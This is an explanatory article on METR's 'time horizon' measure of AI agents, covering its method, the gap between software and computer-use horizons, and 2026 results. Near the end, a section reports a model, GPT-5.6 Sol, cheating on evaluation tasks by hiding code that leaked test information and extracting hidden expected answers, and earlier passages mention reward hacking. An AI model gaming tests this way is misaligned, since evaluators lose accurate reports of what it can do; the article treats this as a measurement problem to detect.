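# How AI agents' time horizons differ between software, computer use and other domains

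## What a time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs commands, edits files or operates other programs, reads the results and chooses its next step. One way to compare agents is by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the working time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure based on this idea, the *time horizon*. The work was done at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR fits a curve to an agent's results to predict how its success rate changes with task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success on half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success on 80% of them.

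David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, estimated in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, that by September 2025 the best agents had a 50% horizon of about two hours on software tasks. He also described a puzzle that the measure was meant to address: models could solve mathematical olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Another of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR, nine months after publication, that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use, where the agent has to look at a screen and operate it, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an agent that completed half of the software tasks that take a person two hours would fail about half of the visual computer tasks that take a person one to three minutes.

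Those figures describe the models of 2025. They raise the more general question of whether a week-long project is hard for agents for the same reasons in every domain, or whether the difficulty comes mainly from operating a screen and, in robotics, a body. Time horizons help answer that question only to the extent that we know how they were measured.

### How METR arrives at the number

METR starts with how long tasks take people. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single decisions that take one to thirty seconds, 97 come from a suite named HCAST and take one minute to thirty hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark named RE-Bench that count as eight hours each. In one three-second task, the person picks out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine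 minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, when the rules have to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, then attempted the longer tasks while being timed. On HCAST they worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for success and for speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow worker affects the geometric mean less. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that excluding failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are,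 because on many of those fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. They had no usable timing for 21 HCAST tasks and estimated the length of those themselves.

Then the agent tries the same tasks. The researchers connect the model to a *harness* (METR calls it a scaffold), software that gives the model tools, feeds it observations and manages its memory. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses six runs, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work.

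Every run is scored as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a threshold, which is the target that the human professionals were working towards or, for RE-Bench, the average score they reached in about eight hours. An agent's *binary score* is the share of tasks it completes in full. Some benchmarks instead give a *partial score*, the average share of checkpoints passed. The two are not comparable, because an agent that gets most of the way through every task but finishes none has a high partial score and a binary score of zero.

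Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This S-shaped curve shows the agent's chance of success falling from near certainty on the shortest tasks to near zero on the longest. Task length is the time a human takes, plotted on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling takes up the same distance. METR reduces the weight of groups of similar tasks so that a dozen variants of one puzzle cannot dominate the fit. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

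The crossing point is a rough estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the METR note, it was unclear whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### The formula and a worked example

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, or how steeply success falls as human time doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half, whatever the slope. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) by exp(β), which is about 1.8 when β = 0.6.

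A slope of β = 0.6 is a reasonable example value. The curve reaches 80% success, where the odds of failure are one to four, at ln(4)/β doublings of human time below the 50% horizon. For β = 0.6 that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.5 and 0.7.

Take two agents with this slope, one with a 100-minute horizon, a little below o3's, and one with a 16-hour horizon. The formula gives them these chances of success:

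| Human time of the task | 100-minute horizon | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 88% |
| 3.2 hours | 36% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 31% |

The 80% horizons are therefore about 20 minutes and about 3.2 hours. The bottom row represents a week-long project, which takes a skilled person about 40 working hours. Kwa and colleagues also count a month in working hours, as 167. A calendar week has 168 hours, so confusing calendar hours with working hours can make a week look like a month. An agent with the same slope would need a 50% horizon of about 200 hours to complete 40-hour projects 80% of the time.

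This arithmetic is illustrative, and the 40-hour row lies beyond the range that METR's earlier suites could measure. The longest task in the original suite takes a person about 30 hours. METR adopted an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, but warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable even with this suite. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite.

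The 80% horizon deserves more caution than the 50% horizon, although it matters more to anyone who wants to delegate work without supervising it. METR derives both from a single fitted curve with only two adjustable parameters, h and β. If an agent improves at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter and can cross 80% at a shorter task length than before. The agent's published 80% horizon would then fall even though it had not become worse at any task. The METR note points out this defect and calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought. It estimates that a benchmark for 99% reliability would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than METR had in its whole suite.

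An agent's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded in every run on roughly a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed attempt therefore helps with only some tasks. The results also show that human time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for an agent, even in the field where METR calibrated it.

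### Running time, bundles of small tasks, and the newcomer

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work on its own. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would develop by trial and error, and because they need to look up less. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may therefore finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in well under a working day. Conversely, leaving an agent running for three days does not mean it has a three-day horizon.

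A second confusion is about what makes a task long. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each take one. Searching an enormous text for a few facts can be split up in the same way. So can forty hours of copying invoices into a database, which is therefore not a week-long task in this sense. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

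Third, a time horizon depends on who the skilled person is. METR's professionals know their trade but are new to the project, so their times are those of a new employee or contractor on the first day. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the code's maintainers on five real issues from one of METR's own repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it. The agents did about as well as their time horizons would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than they would predict from the maintainers' times.

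If those ratios held generally, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between one and three hours of an experienced insider's work. They probably do not hold for large projects. The issues were small, and a newcomer can spend most of a small repair learning the code, which takes up a smaller share of a week-long project. Five issues from a single repository are too few to estimate how quickly the ratio shrinks as projects get longer. Still, "a week's work" is ambiguous unless the reader knows who is doing the work, and METR measures the time a newcomer would take.

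### Tasks in a text window and tasks on a screen

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the AXRP interview, Rein gave several reasons for this. The catastrophic risks that most concern METR depend on what AI systems can do in these fields. AI developers also concentrate on them, and results there are comparatively easy to check with a program, whereas no simple program can check whether a short story is good. Rein accepted the objection that a measure built on the fields developers concentrate on overstates what the models can do elsewhere. He replied that developers may be able to extend their training methods to other work fairly easily if the methods are general, but he treated how far they would transfer as an open question.

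The selection affects the format of the tasks as well as their subject. Most HCAST tasks require no vision because, as Kwa and colleagues note, current models are relatively better at text. A person or an agent can solve all of them by editing text through a shell, a program that accepts typed commands. In most of the tasks, nothing changes until the agent acts, no other agents take part, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. Driving through a city differs in all these respects, and using office software falls somewhere in between.

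Researchers can calculate a time horizon for any field by timing people on a set of tasks and running agents on the same tasks. Each field's horizon is a different number, based on its own reference people and selection of tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a 16-hour horizon in software is, by itself, weak evidence of how well an agent will do with a spreadsheet, on a booking site or in a kitchen.

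A *computer-use agent* is an AI system that operates a computer through its graphical interface, such as windows and menus, with a mouse and keyboard. It may see the screen as an image, or it may read the *page structure*, a text description of what is on the page or screen (for instance, the DOM of a web page or the accessibility tree that screen readers for blind people rely on). An agent that works from the image needs *grounding*, which means finding the right place on the screen for an intended action, such as the coordinates of a button. This problem hardly arises in a shell, where the agent can delete a file by typing one line of text. On a desktop, the same deletion can take a click on an icon, a choice from a menu and a click to confirm, and the agent has to locate each target first. The harness determines whether the agent receives the image, the page structure or both, and sometimes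 whether it may type commands instead of using the interface. The same model can therefore score differently on the same desktop tasks when the harness changes.

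## The 2025 comparison of time horizons across domains

In July 2025, four months after the original paper, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the measure to other kinds of work in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. This was the first systematic comparison of time horizons between fields and the source of the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use. It covers models from early 2025 or before, so the horizons themselves are long out of date.

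### Getting horizons from published scores

Kwa and Cheng looked for benchmarks with public scores for many leading agents and some indication of how long the tasks take people. They found nine, and added METR's own suite and a record of Tesla cars' self-driving. They ran almost no new experiments. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, found only a small set of benchmarks that directly report how long tasks take people.

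METR's original method needs a result for every agent on every task, but most benchmarks publish only one percentage per agent. METR found more detailed results for some benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems with separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. For these benchmarks, METR estimated the horizon h and the slope β by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable.

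Suppose an agent solves 90% of the problems that take a person 8 minutes and 60% of those that take 40 minutes. Its odds of failure rise sixfold, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, over 2.3 doublings of human time. The only logistic curve through both points has a slope of about 0.77 per doubling and a 50% time horizon of about 58 minutes. With three or more levels of difficulty, usually no logistic curve fits every point exactly, so maximum likelihood is used to choose the curve that makes the observed results most probable.

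One overall percentage is not enough to determine both h and β, because a steep curve and a shallow one can produce the same average score. For benchmarks that offered nothing else, METR assumed that β was 0.6, roughly its average on METR's own suite, and searched for the horizon that reproduced the agent's score. Take a benchmark of three tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and an agent with an overall score of 40%. The search tries different horizons and compares the predicted score with the real one:

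| Horizon tried | 1-minute task | 4-minute task | 16-minute task | Predicted overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 77% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 23% | 8% | 27% |
| 2 minutes | 65% | 35% | 14% | 38% |
| 2.25 minutes | 67% | 38% | 15% | 40% |

A horizon of four minutes predicts too high a score and one minute predicts too low a score, and the search settles at about two and a quarter minutes. The search always works because a longer horizon always predicts a higher score.

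The assumed slope matters more the further an agent's score is from 50%. If every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and the agent completes half of them, its horizon is ten minutes whatever the slope. If the agent completes 90% of them, its horizon is about 127 minutes at a slope of 0.6 and 36 minutes at 1.2. METR warns that the method can be badly wrong for horizons far from the benchmark's median task length.

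METR measured growth on each benchmark by fitting a trend line that could bend to the time horizons of models that had set a new record. It calculated the doubling time from the part of the line within the benchmark's range of task lengths.

The procedure depends on longer tasks being harder for the agent. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the human time raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Video length, for example, was a poor guide to how hard a question about the video was, and price was a poor guide to the difficulty of a freelance programming job.

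### Corrections for guessing and for human failure

An agent that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right. METR therefore added a chance level c to the formula, which in the usual form of this correction becomes:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

For a question with n options, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 1/n. For free-response questions, c is zero, except in the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, where METR set it to 1/1000. Correcting for guessing slightly changes what a 50% horizon means. On a four-option test, an agent has a 50% chance of solving a question exactly as long as its horizon and, if it fails to solve it, a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so it gets 62.5% of such questions right.

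The other correction accounts for failed human attempts, which the original method leaves out. For OSWorld and the two mathematics benchmarks, METR divided the human time by the human success rate. The result is the total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded.

OSWorld tests agents on tasks in ordinary desktop software. Its human times come from computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the applications before. According to *OSWorld* (2024), their median time was 111.94 seconds and they completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly. The correction raises the median time to about 155 seconds.

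The effect was much larger in mathematics. The AIME allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and Kwa, who had taken it four times, assumed that the longest question should get five times as much time as the shortest, which gives roughly 5 to 24 minutes per question. METR then divided these times by the estimated success rates of a strong contestant, one who gets about ten questions right. Those rates fell from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the last question counts as about four hours. METR acknowledges that the lengths would be shorter if it had compared the models with the contest's top scorers, so the mathematics horizon depends a good deal on this choice of reference person.

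METR did not correct its own suite in this way, because many of the human failures there had causes that do not apply to models, such as a lack of relevant expertise or effort. It notes that omitting the correction may make the software horizons too short compared with the others. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. Dividing every task length by that success rate would nearly double the software horizon and the gap between software and desktop use. This is an upper limit, since some of those failures had nothing to do with the task.

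### Ten benchmarks side by side

The table covers the benchmarks in METR's main comparison. "Group" marks results that METR gives only for a group of benchmarks. "Calculated" marks values obtained by dividing a software horizon of 100 minutes once by 40 and once by 100. "Read off" marks values from a preliminary chart that Kwa posted before the full study. The doubling time for SWE-bench Verified comes from the original paper by Kwa and colleagues.

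| Benchmark | Source of human time | 50% horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite (software and research) | Timed professionals, with estimates for some tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to open-source code) | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code | 30 to 200 or more minutes (group) | About 70 days |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | Kwa's own typical times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes by difficulty | 50 to 200 or more minutes (group) | 2 to 6 months (group) |
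| MATH (contest problems) | Kwa's times on a sample of problems | 50 to 200 or more minutes (group) | 2 to 6 months (group) |
| Mock AIME (practice versions of the contest) | The exam's time limit, divided among the questions | 50 to 200 or more minutes (group) | About 3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Average of two experts' times | About 110 minutes (read off) | 2 to 6 months (group) |
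| OSWorld (desktop software) | Length of human demonstrations | 1 to 2.5 minutes (calculated) | Similar to software (group) |
| WebArena (websites) | Recordings of people doing the tasks | 1 to 2.5 minutes (calculated) | Similar to software (group) |
| Tesla driving | Distance driven, converted to time | Roughly that of software (read off) | About 20 months |
| RLBench (simulated robot arm) | Length of demonstrations for 18 tasks | No figure in the text | No figure in the text |

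The human times vary a lot in quality. For MATH, Kwa built a small app and answered problems himself, without a calculator, until he had four examples at each of five levels of difficulty. He got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he estimated times from how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. An error of a factor of two in such estimates would not be surprising, and it would change a horizon by about the same factor.

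Even so, METR's main finding about software and reasoning does not depend on precise numbers. METR wanted to know whether its original result, a horizon of about 100 minutes doubling about every four months, was peculiar to its own tasks. Horizons for programming contests, mathematics and science questions were all between 50 and 200 or more minutes, with doubling times of two to six months, so METR's suite was in the middle of the group. In its conclusion, METR puts the lower end of the horizon range at 30 minutes instead of 50.

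### How large the gap was

METR's figures for the gap vary within the study. The summary gives 40 to 100 times. The discussion of the results gives about 50 times for both OSWorld and WebArena, as of March 2025. The conclusion gives about 100 times for OSWorld compared with coding or mathematics, the same ratio as in Kwa's preliminary chart.

The figures are compatible because the software and reasoning group covers a wide range of horizons. A 90-second horizon on the desktop is about 33 times shorter than a 50-minute horizon in one field and about 133 times shorter than a 200-minute horizon in another.

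A rough calculation from other published figures gives a similar result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld. If every task took the corrected median of 155 seconds, a score of 42% and a slope of 0.6 would mean a horizon of about 107 seconds, or 1/56 of 100 minutes. Halving the slope gives about 73 seconds, and doubling it gives about 129. The real benchmark mixes short tasks with some that take people 15 minutes or longer, so this estimate can't replace METR's calculation. But the gap in early 2025 depended very little on the assumed slope, because the best agents' scores were not far from 50%.

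Kwa's view of the cause changed between the two versions. Alongside the preliminary chart, he guessed that models were good at absorbing a lot of information but bad at acting coherently, and a reader replied that poor vision and clumsy mouse use were more likely causes. The full study suggested poor tooling, citing the many mouse-click errors on OSWorld, but said this might not explain the weak results on WebArena, where agents could read the page structure as text. By January 2026, METR (2026) listed poor perception as one cause.

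### How fast each field was improving

According to METR, computer use was improving at about the same rate as software but was about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, a time horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months, behind, and one 100 times shorter is 27 months behind. As long as both fields double at the same rate, the delay and the ratio between their horizons stay the same, even as computer-use agents improve.

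Driving was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR calculated this rate differently from the others, using how far Tesla cars travelled before the driver had to take over. At that rate, a horizon takes about five and a half years to become ten times longer, compared with 13 months in a field that doubles every four months. In Kwa's preliminary chart, the driving horizon was roughly as long as the one for software but was growing slowly, while the desktop horizon was very short and growing fast.

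These rates are less certain than the ranking of the fields. In the preliminary chart, time horizons on mathematics contests had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months, compared with every three months in the full study. For driving, the chart showed sixfold growth over three years, or about 0.9 doublings a year, compared with 0.6 in the full study. Better data and corrections changed both results by a third or more within a few weeks or months, but driving remained by far the slower of the two.

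METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and its page on current time horizons still summarizes the study as showing similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. Later measurements support this for software. In January 2026, METR used its larger task suite to calculate that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

### How well the estimates hold up

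METR tested the assumption that β = 0.6 on benchmarks with enough data to calculate horizons without it. On METR's own suite, horizons calculated from overall scores alone differed from the originals by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. Most of the difference arose because the original method gives less weight to groups of similar tasks. This error is small compared with a gap of 40 to 100 times.

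The shortcut was less accurate for growth rates. On LiveCodeBench it made progress look faster than it was, because the true slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6. As a result, the high scores of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, translated into a much longer horizon when the true horizon was only somewhat longer. For the AIME, METR compared Epoch AI's results for individual questions with overall scores collected elsewhere. The overall scores again suggested faster growth, probably because they did not include some models from early 2024. On GPQA Diamond, the fixed slope distorted the trend because the best models had unusually shallow slopes.

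This matters for computer use, where METR had only overall scores and had to assume the slope, β. If all tasks were the same length, the number of doublings implied by a given rise in scores would be inversely proportional to β. If the true slope on OSWorld were 1.2, the same rise would mean half as many doublings and a doubling time twice as long. The evidence that desktop horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they were far shorter. METR put task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench at the top of its list of future experiments, to test how strongly task length and difficulty are correlated there. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) goes too far in stating that the study "validated" the method across domains, because for those four benchmarks METR assumed the relationship that a validation would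 have to test.

The ratio between two horizons may not reflect the difference in ability, because METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's software data without that assumption and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The gap between desktop and software horizons in 2025 spans this flat stretch. If desktop tasks follow the same pattern, a 50-fold gap was a smaller difference in ability than it sounds. But the 228 tasks in the analysis are software tasks, so this is only a possibility for desktop tasks.

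The scores also have problems that choosing a different slope would not fix. Public leaderboards mix results from different harnesses, and some OSWorld entries used a small extra model for grounding. The LiveCodeBench leaderboard started with Claude 3 Haiku, although the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored much higher. Leaving out a strong early model lowers the start of the trend and makes later progress look faster.

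### One short horizon, and many missing fields

METR's most important caveat is that it had examined few fields with short horizons. The only one it names in its list of limitations is OSWorld, and it says it did not know whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. WebArena had a similarly short horizon, but it also tests computer use, so it adds little evidence about other weak areas. Results from computer use alone cannot show whether agents generally struggle outside text or whether screens pose a special problem.

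The choice of benchmarks may also make progress look too fast. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to write benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon. METR thinks all of its benchmarks are easier than real work in the same fields. It could not determine whether time horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor or are also growing more slowly.

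The benchmarks leave out most of the economy. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks test hardly any of the skills these jobs require. Text-based office work has since received more attention. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the labour market. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

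Taken at face value, that puts the 50% horizon for such work above an hour and a half as early as mid-2024. Calling it a horizon may be misleading, however, because the same study found that human time was a poor predictor of whether the models succeeded, according to Nguyen and Fithian. In such cases, METR recommends reporting the success percentage instead. The researchers also used only tasks they had judged a language model could attempt. Still, the results suggest that long horizons in early 2025 extended beyond programming and contests, and that models could do much office work when it was given to them as text.

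METR forecast that even fields where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years. Going from a two-minute horizon to a 40-hour one takes about ten doublings, or about three and a half years at one doubling every four months and six years at one every seven months. Software, starting from 100 minutes, needs fewer than five doublings, or about a year and a half at the faster rate. The first part of that growth has clearly happened for desktop use. In OSWorld 2.0, a successor benchmark, about 70% of the tasks take people more than an hour, and the best agent on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* completes 44% of them in full.

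## Software, research and mathematics in 2026

At the start of 2025, the best agents had a 50% time horizon of roughly an hour on METR's software tasks. By May 2026 the longest horizon was at least 16 hours, and press reports on METR's November update put it at about a working week. METR measured the early part of this rise fairly well, but the later figures are much less certain because it was running out of tasks that the best agents failed.

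### From one hour to sixteen

Most of these measurements come from METR's enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. To build it, METR added 73 HCAST tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were open to reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and retested 14 models.

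The table tracks the leading models on this suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
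| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All rows but the last show METR's January values. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so these values are slightly out of date.

Measured horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours on the original suite, and the new tasks lengthened it by 55%. The same change shortened the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The new test framework had a smaller effect. When METR ran the original tasks in both frameworks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

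The trend became steeper on the new suite because the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. A horizon that doubles every 131 days becomes about seven times longer in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days becomes about 17 times longer. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The measured growth rate therefore depends on the suite as well as the models.

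The doublings since early 2025 probably represent more progress than the earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range each doubling of human time adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range, so its successors could reach 30 minutes with relatively small gains in ability. The later rise from one hour to twelve was entirely above it.

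On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours. The result caused some alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the alarm was unjustified because success on half of the attempts is a low bar and does not show reliable performance. He also disputed the claim that the model had "broken" the chart, since METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

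Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon does not mean an agent can be trusted with 16-hour tasks. METR's two figures for Mythos Preview imply a slope of about 0.57 for the curve relating its success rate to task length. If that curve held at higher reliability, the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half an hour.

Reliability had also been improving. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* put the model's 80% horizon on the original suite at 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Its 50% horizon was more than ten times longer, which implies an unusually flat success curve with a slope of about 0.4. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was nearly seven times that of Opus 4.5, although the change of suite may explain some of the difference.

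### Why the suite stopped separating models

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. If the agent also completes many of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would drop. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that scores bunch near the maximum when an ordinary benchmark becomes too easy, whereas METR's suite produces a very wide confidence interval.

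The upper end of the interval is about four times the lower end for Opus 4.5 and more than 12 times for Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. The model's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had really accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

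A rough calculation shows why having so few long tasks leaves so much uncertainty. Suppose all 31 tasks of eight hours or more took exactly 12 hours, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon either always succeeded or always failed on each. By chance alone, its score on a random set of 31 such tasks would usually fall between about 32% and 68%. At a slope of 0.6, those scores correspond to horizons of about 5 and 28 hours. The 5-hour figure is close to the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The upper end is much higher than 28 hours, as expected, because the suite has hardly any tasks long enough to rule out a horizon of 40 or 60 hours.

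Most of the human times for the long tasks are estimates, which adds another source of error. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The recalculation treated each task's human time as uncertain, whereas METR had treated it as exact, and this widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

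Accounting for failed human attempts in the same reanalysis made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, well below the upper limit of a near doubling implied by the overall human success rate. In every variation, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The growth rate is therefore much less sensitive than the horizons to errors in human times, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

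The estimated growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. Those tasks would then appear shorter than if the people who did the easier tasks had attempted them. Correcting for this would lengthen recent models' horizons relative to those of older models, meaning progress was faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. The post deserves less weight than a reviewed study because it is an individual's work and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the code is public.

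Timing people on longer tasks would help, but it is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 30 such tasks would cost at least $720,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could leave their ordinary work for a month, and some of them would fail the task.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

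In June 2026, METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often got the right result in ways the task did not allow. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It also found that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

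An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent attempts a set of 16-hour tasks, completes a third of them honestly, cheats on a third and fails the rest. With a slope of 0.6, there are three ways to calculate its horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 33% | About 7 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 50% | 16 hours |
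| Count it as success | 67% | About 36 hours |

None of these choices is clearly right. Counting every run in which the agent cheats as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting those runs as successes gives the agent credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out would be fair if the agent cheated at random, but it may cheat most often on the tasks it finds hardest, in which case the remaining runs overstate its ability.

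METR thinks the instructions in the harness, as well as the model, can affect the rate of cheating. A suite of longer tasks would not solve the cheating problem, because long tasks also have tests and files that an agent can exploit.

### The November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 covers public models and the abilities most relevant to AI research and development, which its full title describes as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the times humans take on the longer new tasks are estimates. The update therefore extends the scale without making those times more certain.

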